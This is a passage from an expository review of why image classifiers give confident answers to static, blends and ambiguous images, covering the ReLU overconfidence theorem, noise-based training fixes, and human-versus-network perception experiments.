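All three networks gave confident answers to meaningless images, and the newest, ViT-B/16, needed the fewest attempts in most of the searches. The images in the last column differed from plain black in only 1% to 4% of their pixels. With the shorter search used in 2015, static reached a median confidence of only 26% on AlexNet, close to the original 21.59%, so the original figure was low mostly because the search stopped early. Confidence stayed lower for some classes, and ResNet-50's mean for the last column was 80%, well below the median. ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and ViT-B/16 from 2020, so it is less clear how the newest classifiers would respond.

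Adding fooling images to the training set as an extra class has had mixed results. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet this way, the median confidence for new patterned images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. LeNet barely benefited, and new searches still produced images with a median confidence of at least 72% after each of up to 14 rounds of retraining. Gupta and colleagues retrained three networks, and their own search still reached median confidences above 97% on all three when it could test 150,000 images per class. But they retrained only the last layer of each network, and retraining the whole network might have helped more.

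### Why confidence can grow without limit

These searches found particular points where classifiers gave confident answers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common type of network, such points exist in almost every direction if the input can move far enough.

The proof concerns networks whose nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given picture, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, every layer only computes weighted sums and adds constants, so each logit is an affine function of the pixel values, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise affine. It divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides and applies a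 different affine function in each. The number of regions may be huge, but it is finite because there are finitely many on-off patterns.

If every pixel value of a picture x is multiplied by a scale factor α, increasing α moves the input along a ray that starts at the origin, where every value is zero, and passes through x. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

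In that last region, the logit of class k is

α × s_k + a_k

where s_k is the weighted sum of x's pixel values, using the region's weights for class k, and a_k is a constant. The margin between classes k and j is then

α × (s_k − s_j) + (a_k − a_j)

The second part stays fixed while the first grows in proportion to α. The class with the largest s eventually wins, its lead over every other class keeps growing, and softmax gives it a confidence that approaches 1. With two classes and a margin of 0.5α, for example:

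| Scale factor (α) | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The winning class may differ from the one the network assigned to the original picture. If the first class's margin over the other were 0.5α − 3, the other class would win until α reached 6. The first class would win after that, and its confidence would be 0.999 at α = 20.

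The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

Corrections made after training also have limited effect. Dividing every logit by 2 would halve the margin in the example to 0.25α, so the confidence would reach 0.993 at a scale factor of 20 instead of 10. Refusing to answer below some confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the confidence passes any threshold below 1 once the scale factor is large enough.

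### A classifier that becomes uncertain far away

Not every classifier behaves like this. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compare the input with stored examples. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms e^(−γd²), one per example, where d is the example's distance from the input and γ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from all the examples, every term is almost zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K.

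The proof bounds the margin by A × e^(−γr²), where r is the distance to the nearest example and A measures how much the weights differ between classes. For two classes with A = 10 and γ = 1, the confidence is at most 0.975 at a distance of 1 and at most 0.55 at a distance of 2, and it is practically 0.5 at a distance of 3. Hein and colleagues call it an important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee.

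### What happens within the range of real images

The paper acknowledges that the theorem is limited because pixel values are bounded. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), a pixel at 0.5 reaches the maximum when α is 2. In the example above, the confidence at that point is only 0.73. An input scaled by 10 is a valid image only if none of its original values exceeded 0.1.

Hein and colleagues measured how much random noise had to be scaled up before ordinary networks classified it with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images. When they brought these inputs back into the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% still got a confidence above 95%. But the resulting images were no longer on the original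 ray, so the theorem does not explain the result. They were also unusual even for noise, because at a scale factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values would exceed the maximum and end up at full brightness.

Ordinary noise and unfamiliar photographs give a better idea of what happens in practice. Hein and colleagues made noise images from random pixels or from the shuffled pixels of training images, then blurred them and stretched the contrast. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.825 on this noise, compared with 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test photographs. On photographs from four other collections, the mean ranged from 0.738 to 0.800. Confidence spread evenly over the ten classes would be 0.1 for each. The network was therefore less confident on unfamiliar images, but still far too confident for images that belonged to none of its classes.

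The MNIST network had a mean confidence of 0.463 on noise and 0.821 on handwritten letters. Letters look more like digits than noise does, and some are nearly identical to digits, so high confidence on them is easier to understand.

### Training for low confidence on noise

The simplest remedy is to include noise in training. Hein and colleagues call their version confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Half of each training batch is ordinary photographs, with the usual cross-entropy loss. The other half is noise images, for which the loss is the logarithm of the largest predicted class probability. This loss is lowest when all classes have the same probability.

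The trouble is that a network may learn to give low confidence to typical noise while staying confident on slightly different noise. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore looks for the worst case. For each noise image, it searches nearby images for one with high confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. It then trains the network to be uncertain about that image instead. The table gives the mean confidence of CIFAR-10 networks, where "optimized noise" is noise changed by a similar but longer search:

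| Images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimized noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Objects of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

Both methods solved the problem for ordinary noise without increasing the error on test photographs, but only ACET worked on optimized noise. Neither made a noticeable difference for objects of other classes or for classrooms. Hein and colleagues found that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are similar in structure to the training images. House numbers have plain shapes and backgrounds, so they may be easier to separate from CIFAR-10 photographs. For a network trained on house numbers, ACET lowered the mean confidence on classrooms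 from 0.722 to 0.148.

ACET also did not remove the growth in confidence that the theorem predicts. The scale factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results. The team retrained CIFAR-10 networks with CEDA and ACET and tested them on noise made by a later recipe. Mean confidence was 61% with CEDA and 65% with ACET, compared with 86% for standard training. On completely random pixels, it was 10% with either method. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how closely the test noise matches the training noise. For ImageNet networks, neither method changed mean confidence by more than about one percentage point on any of five collections of unfamiliar photographs.

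### When outputs drift towards a constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that in many cases confidence fell as images became less like the training data, although the results so far might suggest that it tends to rise. The networks' outputs moved closer to a single answer that was roughly the same for every image.

That answer was close to the best constant guess, the single output that would minimize the training loss if the network gave it for every picture. With cross-entropy loss, this output assigns each class its share of the training set. A CIFAR-10 network would give each class 0.1, since the ten classes are equally common. If 90% of the training pictures were cats, the constant guess would be "cat" with a confidence of 0.9, so a network that drifts towards the constant guess can still be confident.

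Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, most of them image datasets, with changes such as added noise, blur, and sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its images from the training images. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the main network's outputs tended to be to the constant guess. They found this pattern with convolutional networks and transformers, and with three loss functions.

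Kang and colleagues trace this behavior to the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, which after training respond strongly only to the small set of directions that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar image produces features that lie partly outside those directions, so the next layer's response is weaker. Over several layers the signal shrinks, and the output depends increasingly on the constants that each layer adds. When Kang and colleagues computed the network's output with no signal from a late layer, it was close to the best constant guess.

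Shrinking the logits lowers the classifier's confidence, the reverse of what happens when training enlarges them. Suppose the constants are all zero and the signal from the cat photograph, which has logits of 4, 2 and −1, shrinks to a quarter of its strength. The logits become 1, 0.5 and −0.25, and the confidence drops from 0.876 to 0.53. With no signal left, each class gets a probability of one third.

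A standard classifier still has to name a class at that point, so Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. On CIFAR-10, the best constant guess for the reward of naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5. A network that drifts towards this guess will decline, because 0 is better than −3.5. In the experiments, these networks declined more often as the images became less familiar, while standard classifiers almost never declined, even when given the option.

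There were exceptions. Digit photographs altered to cause mistakes produced larger signals than ordinary ones, and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, the outputs moved towards the constant guess when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they were speckled with noise. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Unfamiliar images can thus contain a strong version of a feature that the network uses.

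### Which pattern to expect

The two results are compatible because they describe different changes to the input. Scaling a picture makes its signal stronger, while changing its content can make the signal weaker. Suppose an unfamiliar picture has a margin of 0.05α instead of 0.5α. At normal brightness the confidence is only 0.51, in line with Kang and colleagues' results. If α could increase to 100, the confidence would reach 0.993, as the theorem requires. Real pixel values can't be scaled that far, and Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes inputs of limited size.

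Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also argue that the two patterns belong to different settings. They expect unlimited growth in networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalization layers, and a drift towards a constant in many image classifiers. One of their reasons is that softmax outputs are bounded. That alone does not keep confidence low, since the logits can still grow and push the largest probability towards 1, as they do in Hein and colleagues' proof.

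Many recent networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that behaves almost the same for large inputs. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks to predict the square of a number. The outputs of 14 kept growing as inputs moved outside the training range in either direction, so switching to a smoother function does not prevent the growth.

Layer normalization can stop a network's outputs from growing without limit as inputs move further from the training data. It rescales the values inside a layer to a fixed average and spread, which largely cancels the effect of making an input larger. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, some training sets lead to unlimited growth.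 The proof assumes training with squared error, not cross-entropy. Small networks of ordinary width showed the same difference with and without the layer.

A classifier can be confident even when its outputs are bounded. With two classes and a margin of at most 10, confidence can reach 0.99995. Vision Transformers contain layer normalization, yet Gupta and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 was the easiest of their three networks to fool.

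Other work gives conditions under which confidence should fall. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) considers networks in neural collapse, a late stage of training when the features of all pictures in a class cluster around one point. It shows that, with weight decay, pictures from unfamiliar classes end up near the origin of the feature space, and their average output gives every class the same probability. This describes a limit that real networks may not reach. Hein and colleagues used weight decay in all their networks, and the CIFAR-10 one still had a mean confidence above 0.7 on every unfamiliar collection.

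Tang and colleagues' measurements for standard networks show how much the result varies:

| Trained on | Own test photographs | Unfamiliar photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 77% to 86% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 48% to 57% | 92% |
| ImageNet | 80% | 36% to 48% | not reported |

The ranges cover the average confidence on four or five collections of photographs. Networks with more classes were less confident on unfamiliar photographs, perhaps because the probability is divided among more classes, though the test collections also differed. The ImageNet figures best fit the idea of a drift towards a constant guess, but they are still far above the 0.1% that an even guess over a thousand classes would give. An average of 36% to 48% is also compatible with many confident mistakes. A threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet test photographs would also accept between 53% and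 72% of the unfamiliar ones.

The CIFAR-100 network was more confident on noise than on its own test photographs, although noise looks much stranger to people than a photograph of an object outside the network's classes. How strange an image looks is therefore a poor guide to the network's confidence. That confidence depends on how strongly the image activates the features the network uses to tell its classes apart.

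Optimized images are the extreme case, because the search selects for those features. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compares unfamiliar and optimized images using AUROC, which here is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unusual one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. Confidence separated familiar photographs from house numbers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.890. For photographs altered by an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the AUROC was 0.023, so the altered photograph had the higher confidence about 98% of the time.

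## What people and networks report when two photographs are overlaid

A confident answer to random static is clearly a mistake, because static shows nothing from the classifier's categories. It is less obvious that a classifier should hesitate over a blend, which shows two of them. If people also see only one of the two photographs, a single answer may be reasonable. In one experiment, people named what they saw when blends were flashed on a screen, and in another, people estimated the mixing ratio.

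### Naming objects after a brief glimpse

Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, averaged pairs of photographs with equal weights, using 180 ImageNet photographs from different classes. They recruited 600 people online and showed half of them these blends and the other half a different kind of mixture, described below. Each person saw 30 images for about 100 milliseconds each, which is long enough to recognize an ordinary photograph but too short to move the eyes for a second look. After each image, the participant typed the object or objects they had seen, or "none".

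The team ran the same kinds of mixture through two networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, VGG19 and ResNet. To decide which photograph a network had recognized, they compared its output for the blend with its output for each original. If any of the five highest-ranked classes for the blend was also among the top five for an original, that original counted as recognized. They used five classes because ImageNet's classes are narrow and many pictures fit several of them. The table also includes two variations on this rule:

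| Observer | One photograph | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.5% | 6.0% | 23.2% |
| VGG19, top five classes | 76.5% | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| ResNet, top five classes | 74.2% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| VGG19, top two classes | 74.5% | 4.1% | 21.4% |
| VGG19, top five, noise added to the logits | 68.8% | 10.0% | 20.6% |

Recognizing one photograph seems to make recognizing the other less likely. People named exactly one photograph in 70.5% of trials and both in 6.0%, so they recognized any given photograph in about 41%. If recognizing one had no effect on recognizing the other, they would have named both in about 17% of trials. VGG19 recognized any given photograph in 56% of cases, which would give 31% for both, but it recognized both in only 17.4%. Some people may have typed one object and moved on, which may explain part of their shortfall.

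VGG19 recognized both photographs almost three times as often as people did, but that difference depends on the scoring rule. The network recognized both in 17.4% of blends when its top five classes counted, but in only 4.1% when its top two did. Adding random noise to the logits also brought the network's results close to people's, and Gruber and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people's answers are more variable. However, they chose the amount of noise that gave the best match, so this is weak evidence for their explanation. The share of blends in which only one photograph was recognized barely changed with the scoring rule.

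The rule also uses only the order of the classes, not the network's confidence in them. Suppose a network gives a cat–dog blend a probability of 0.98 for "cat" and 0.001 for "dog", and "dog" still ranks in the top five. The blend counts as "both", although the network is almost certain of "cat". If instead four unrelated classes get 0.15 each, "cat" gets 0.14 and "dog" ranks far below the top five, the blend counts as "one photograph", although the network is very unsure. The experiment therefore measures which photograph dominates and cannot show whether the networks were overconfident.

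### Which photograph wins

When people and VGG19 each recognized only one photograph, the network's choice matched the most common human choice 79.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Some mismatches may be blends where people disagreed with each other.

To find out what makes a photograph win, Gruber and colleagues measured six features of each original and fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the odds of winning from the ratio of a feature in the two photographs. For example, the coefficient of the gradient, a measure of edges and fine detail, was 1.38 for people. If one photograph has twice the gradient of the other, its odds of winning are therefore 2 to the power of 1.38, or 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 72%. Converting all the coefficients in this way gives:

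| Feature | People: chance that the photograph with twice as much wins | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (edges and fine detail) | 72% | 77% |
| Low frequencies (coarse structure) | 69% | 68% |
| Overall contrast | 62% | 56% |
| Colourfulness | 52% | 60% |
| Saturation | 50% | 58% |
| Brightness | 51% | 51% |

The gradient alone correctly predicted the winner in 74.0% of cases for people and 77.2% for VGG19. The best set of features reached 78.6% and 81.0%. A few simple measurements thus predict the network's winner about as well as people's choices do. Much of the 79% agreement could come from a shared advantage for detailed pictures, in which case it would be little evidence of whether people and networks recognize objects in similar ways. Unequal edge strength may also be one reason the mixing ratio is a poor target for some blends.

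Colour influenced VGG19 but had almost no effect on people. Gruber and colleagues suggest training networks on pictures with altered colours to reduce this difference.

They also compared each layer's activity on the blend with its activity on the two originals, to find the stage at which one photograph comes to dominate in VGG19. The activity was slightly closer to that for the dominant photograph from the first layers onwards. The gap grew sharply in the last three layers, which combine the features found earlier into class scores. VGG19 has no feedback from later layers to earlier ones, so one photograph can dominate without it.

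### Mixtures of phase and magnitude

The other half of the participants saw images built with the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern has a strength, called its magnitude, and a position, called its phase. Gruber and colleagues combined the magnitudes from one photograph with the phases from another. The phases largely determine where edges fall, and earlier research had found that people are more sensitive to phase than to magnitude.

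People recognized the photograph that supplied the phases in 54.7% of trials and recognized nothing in 45.0%. They never recognized the photograph that supplied the magnitudes. VGG19 recognized only the phase photograph in 36.3% of cases and nothing in 59.6%. In the remaining 4.0%, it matched the magnitude photograph or both photographs, compared with 2.0% expected by chance. ResNet's results were somewhat closer to people's, as it recognized the phase photograph in 42.1% of cases and nothing in 53.6%.

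VGG19 missed both photographs less often than people did on 50/50 blends, but more often on these mixtures. Adding noise to the logits made VGG19 resemble people on the 50/50 blends, but on these mixtures it made the network's recognition even worse, and so less like theirs. This is a further reason to doubt that noise explains the difference between VGG19 and people.

What people report can also depend on their distance from the image. *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans* (2022) uses hybrid images, which add the fine detail of one picture to a blurred version of another. People see the detailed picture from close up and the blurred one from far away. The study tested several networks on 63,000 hybrids of ten kinds of fruit and found a qualitative match with human perception. Unless an experiment fixes the viewing distance, such images have no single human answer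 to compare with a network's.

### Estimating the mixing ratio

Collins and colleagues ran two experiments on blends of CIFAR-10 test images. In one, the midpoint task, 70 people looked for the blend that seemed halfway between two named classes. For each of 249 pairs of images, they chose among eleven versions, with mixing ratios from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Forty-five people stepped through the versions with the keyboard. The other 25 saw all eleven at once in random order, so they could not find the middle by counting.

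The average choice for a typical pair was close to 0.5, though many individual choices were not. Collins and colleagues found no strong effect of the starting ratio, which was either 0.1 or 0.9. For 101 of the 249 pairs, the average choice differed from 0.5 by at least 0.15 in at least one version of the task, but only nine pairs passed this threshold in every version. Each person judged 30 pairs, and each version collected only about three judgments per pair. When people saw a pair again, their choice typically changed by 0.1. Many of the 101 differences could therefore be due to chance, while the nine consistent ones are more likely to reflect the images.

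In the ratio task described earlier, the 81 participants gave each estimate on one slider and their confidence in it on another. The set contained 2,070 blends, 46 for each of the 45 pairs of classes, with ratios of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The median estimates formed a rough S-shape when plotted against the true ratio, changing slowly near the ends and faster around the middle. The curves for individual pairs varied widely, and a few reversed direction, so that adding more of a class lowered people's estimate of it. With only 46 blends per pair, one odd image can cause such a reversal.

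Confidence fell towards the midpoint:

| Mixing ratio | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 |

These numbers describe confidence in the estimated ratio, so they cannot be compared with softmax probabilities. Someone who is certain that a picture is half cat and half dog should set the ratio to 0.5 and the confidence to 1. A softmax classifier has only one set of numbers to express both. Collins and colleagues did not train participants to give calibrated answers, and the standard deviation across participants (0.17 to 0.20) was larger than the drop in confidence from 0.79 to 0.63. The drop suggests that people find evenly mixed images harder to judge, but the 0.63 figure has little meaning by itself.

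### Categorical perception

Collins and colleagues connect the S-shaped curve to categorical perception, an effect psychologists first described in speech. In categorical perception, people's labels switch abruptly near the boundary when a stimulus changes in equal steps from one category to another. People also distinguish two neighbouring stimuli more easily if they lie on opposite sides of the boundary than if they belong to the same category.

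Newell and Bülthoff (2000), in *Categorical Perception of Familiar Objects*, looked for both signs using pictures of objects. They made sequences of eleven shapes between two objects, such as a wine bottle and a Coke bottle. In the discrimination task, 45 students saw one shape for a tenth of a second and, a second later, chose which of two shapes matched it. In the labelling task, they decided which of the two end objects each shape resembled more.

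Nine of the 15 pairs of objects met the researchers' criterion for categorical perception, including all five pairs in which both objects were of the same kind, such as two bottles or two lamps. Two of the other six met it in a harder version of the experiment with 16 other students. The effect was stronger for pairs that people rated as more similar, with a correlation of 0.74.

This is limited evidence that the effect would occur in CIFAR-10 blends. Each intermediate shape was a single solid object, whereas a blend overlays two objects, and many pairs of classes, such as cat and ship, look nothing alike. Collins and colleagues also tested only how people labelled the blends, not how well they distinguished neighbouring ones.

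Speech researchers have since questioned whether the effect shows that perception itself is categorical. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, calls the effect an artefact of the tasks. Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks*, explain how tasks can produce it. If a sound seems 60% like "b" and 40% like "p", a listener who always presses the likelier button will answer "b" every time. The answers then jump at the boundary, even if what the listener hears changes gradually.

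Discrimination tasks have a different problem, because people may forget the exact stimulus and compare remembered labels instead. Apfelbaum and colleagues cite a colour experiment in which the advantage at the boundary disappeared when people saw all the colours at once and had nothing to remember. Newell and Bülthoff's students had to remember a shape for a second, so labels may have helped them too. Collins and colleagues avoided the problem of forced choices by using a slider, which let people give any ratio.

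Networks show a similar effect inside their layers. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, explain why training should produce it. They consider a system whose internal signals are noisy and show that its coding cost depends on a ratio at each point along the path between two categories:

coding cost = ½ × average of (sensitivity of the category ÷ sensitivity of the internal signals)

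Category sensitivity measures how much the class probabilities change when the input changes slightly. For the idealized cat–dog path described earlier, with a margin of 20λ − 10, it equals 400 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of "cat". The sensitivity is 100 at the midpoint, about 7 for a 70/30 blend and 0.02 for the pure cat photograph. To keep the penalty low, the internal signals must change fastest near the boundary, where mistakes are most likely.

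Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal then trained or examined networks on handwritten digits, on cats and dogs, and on ImageNet. After training, neighbouring images near a class boundary produced activity that differed more than it did for neighbouring images within a class, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. The networks' output curve resembles people's, but this does not establish a shared cause, because a softmax output is S-shaped even when the logits change linearly.

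### How long people look

Participants also had far more time in the ratio task, where they spent a median of 8.41 seconds on each blend, about 80 times as long as in the naming experiment.

When someone stares steadily at two overlaid images, one can become clearer while the other fades, and then the reverse happens. Researchers call this monocular rivalry, to distinguish it from binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image. *On the Discovery of Monocular Rivalry by Tscherning in 1898* (O'Shea, Roeber and Wade, 2017) traces the first description to Marius Tscherning, an eye researcher who noticed the effect after looking at a grid for eight to ten seconds. It also occurs with complex pictures, such as faces and houses, though one image seldom disappears completely.

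O'Shea, Parker and colleagues (2009), in *Monocular rivalry exhibits three hallmarks of binocular rivalry*, found that people were worse at noticing a brief contrast change in an image while it was faded than while it was clear, but this suppression was much weaker than in binocular rivalry. So a person who looks at a blend for several seconds may see the cat more clearly at one moment and the dog at another, usually with both still visible. These changes probably had little effect on the ratio estimates of Collins and colleagues, which differed by a median of 0.03 when people saw the same blend twice.

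A glimpse of 100 milliseconds is too short for these alternations. Carter and Cavanagh (2007), in *Onset Rivalry*, found that even the first second of binocular rivalry differs from what follows. They showed red stripes to one eye and green stripes to the other. When the stripes appeared for one second at a time with long gaps, the same colour dominated nearly every time. Each colour dominated for about half the time when the stripes stayed on for a minute, so the colour that dominates at first is a poor guide to what people see later.

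Carter and Cavanagh also cite earlier work in which people saw the two images fused for roughly the first 150 milliseconds. If the same is true of overlaid photographs, most people in the naming experiment failed to name a second object that was still visible to them, probably because they didn't have time to identify it. With a few more seconds, they might well have named both objects more than 6% of the time. The time limit makes the comparison with a single pass through a network fairer in one way, because people can't take a second look, but it also makes them seem more inclined to see only one photograph than they would be in ordinary viewing.

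*Color and Luminance Influence, but Can Not Explain, Binocular Rivalry Onset Bias* reports that a slight imbalance in contrast between the eyes can be enough to determine which image dominates at first, and that people may not see the weaker image at all during that time. Contrast also helped predict people's choices in the naming experiment, more than it helped predict VGG19's.

### Small pictures and named classes

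CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to recognize even before blending. To see whether this affected people's confidence in the blends, Collins and colleagues used the votes that Peterson and colleagues had collected on the original images. People were markedly less confident about a blend when voters had disagreed about both of its source images than when they had agreed about both. Low resolution therefore explains some of the doubt people reported, but it is unclear how much, because the ratio task had no unblended images for comparison. The larger ImageNet photographs avoid most of this problem, but the 100-millisecond exposure introduced another source of doubt.

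Telling people the two source classes makes the task easier, and a standard classifier gets no such help. Someone who knows that a grey smudge is part cat and part ship can look for ears and a hull, and never has to consider "frog". Collins and colleagues ran a small follow-up in which eight people judged 100 blends without being told the source classes. They named the most likely class with a percentage, could add a second class, and ruled out any classes they thought were definitely absent. On average, 38.3% of the probability went to classes that were in neither source image. The exact figure is uncertain because only two people judged each blend and the procedure spread some probability over every class that a person had not ruled out. The result still supports the idea that a network's label for a blend can be reasonable even when it matches neither source.

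The comparison with the ratio task would be fairer if the classifier had the same hint. If its probabilities for a blend are 0.3 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.6 for frog, one could drop every class except cat and dog and rescale the rest to 0.75 and 0.25. This removes the third label but leaves the ratio of cat to dog unchanged. Even then, participants used the slider to estimate how much of each class went into the picture, whereas softmax gives the probability that each class is the single correct answer. Collins and colleagues also asked participants to predict what other people would say, which may differ from what they saw themselves.

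### Training on people's answers

People's judgments could also serve as training labels. Collins and colleagues trained two types of network on 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images plus the 2,070 blends, and changed only the labels of the blends. They then tested the networks on 3,000 ordinary images, comparing the outputs with the votes from Peterson and colleagues. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

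| Labels for the blends | Cross-entropy with human votes | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No blends in training | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| Random labels | 2.11 | 0.24 |
| Equal probability for every class | 2.16 | 0.25 |
| The true mixing ratio, as in mixup | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| People's average estimate of the ratio | 1.78 | 0.24 |
| People's estimate, softened by their confidence | 1.48 | 0.19 |

Replacing the true ratio with people's estimate made the results slightly worse. The labels helped only when they also included people's uncertainty. Collins and colleagues included it by smoothing each blend's label over all ten classes. The amount of smoothing was 50 × 0.0001^ω, where ω is the stated confidence. At the average confidence for an even blend, 0.63, this is about 0.15. The usual form of additive smoothing adds the same amount to every class and rescales the total to one. With that form,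 a label of 0.5 and 0.5 would become about 0.26 for each source class and 0.06 for each of the other eight.

Nearly half the probability would then go to classes in neither source image, which is not far from the 38.3% that people assigned when nobody told them the classes. The softened labels may have worked better partly because they restored possibilities that the ratio task had excluded. Another explanation is that soft labels discourage large margins, whatever the source of the softness. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't train a network on labels with the same average smoothing but no link to people's confidence. They also chose the smoothing formula by testing several settings on held-out CIFAR-10 images, an advantage the plain mixing ratio did not have.

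Normal mixup training creates new blends for each batch, so people cannot label them all. Collins and colleagues instead fitted an S-shaped curve to people's estimates for each pair of classes and used it to convert mixing ratios into labels. Networks trained on these labels had a cross-entropy of 1.16, compared with 1.15 for ordinary mixup, and both methods had a calibration error of 0.10. The curves did not include people's confidence, which was the only part of their answers that had improved the results in the experiment with 2,070 blends.

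## How people and classifiers judge ambiguous and fooling images

A blend of two photographs contains two objects, which people can often tell apart, whereas in most everyday ambiguity a single object fits two descriptions. The classic example is the duck-rabbit, a nineteenth-century drawing in which the duck's bill is also the rabbit's ears. Drawings like this are hard to vary in small, even steps, but image generators can now produce such a series, so researchers can measure where people and classifiers switch from one answer to the other.

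### A duck-rabbit series made from words

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to images and teach a network to predict that noise. The trained model can start from pure noise and remove a little at each step until a new image appears. To steer this process with a text prompt, a second network called CLIP turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the diffusion model uses the embedding at every step.

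Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, encoded the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit" and mixed the embeddings:

mixed embedding = (1 − α) × duck embedding + α × rabbit embedding

The descriptions of the two animals are mixed before the model generates an image. When α is 0.5, the model uses a single description halfway between the two animals and removes noise until the image fits it, producing one hybrid animal instead of two overlaid ones. A second setting, the guidance scale, controls how strictly the image follows the description.

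The team made 300 images by combining five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, six guidance scales and ten random starting points. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and then chose "duck" or "rabbit". Eight ImageNet classifiers processed the same images.

For each observer, the team fitted a psychometric function, an S-shaped curve for the share of "rabbit" answers:

share of "rabbit" answers = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (α − boundary)))

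The boundary is the value of α at which the observer answers "rabbit" half the time. The slope there is β ÷ 4, and a steeper slope means a more abrupt switch between answers. The fitted curves also allow for a few mistakes at both ends of the α range.

| Guidance scale | Boundary, people | Boundary, eight classifiers | Slope, people | Slope, all classifiers but AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.43 | 3.9 | 4.1 to 5.7 |
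| 5 | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.43 | 6.2 | 6.7 to 8.1 |
| 7.5 | 0.48 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 6.4 | 7.1 to 8.5 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.44 | 6.4 | 7.5 to 9.2 |
| 12.5 | 0.49 | 0.43 to 0.46 | 6.1 | 6.9 to 9.1 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.43 to 0.46 | 6.8 | 8.5 to 9.0 |

A boundary below 0.5 shows a bias towards rabbit, because the observer answers "rabbit" half the time when the description is still mostly duck. At every guidance scale, every classifier had a stronger rabbit bias than people did. Seven of the eight classifiers also switched more sharply. The exception was AlexNet, whose slope fell from 7.2 at a guidance scale of 7.5 to 3.9 at 15.

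ResNet-50's answers shift only modestly more sharply than people's. At a guidance scale of 7.5, ResNet-50 had a slope of 7.9. Ignoring slips, its share of "rabbit" answers rises from 10% to 90% as α increases by 0.14, compared with 0.17 for people.

The exact slopes are also doubtful, because most lie above their own 95% confidence intervals. For example, people's slope at a guidance scale of 7.5 is 6.37, but its interval runs from 4.38 to 5.90. The intervals still support the ranking at the highest guidance scale, where six of the eight classifiers have intervals entirely above people's, but at the lowest scale all eight overlap with people's.

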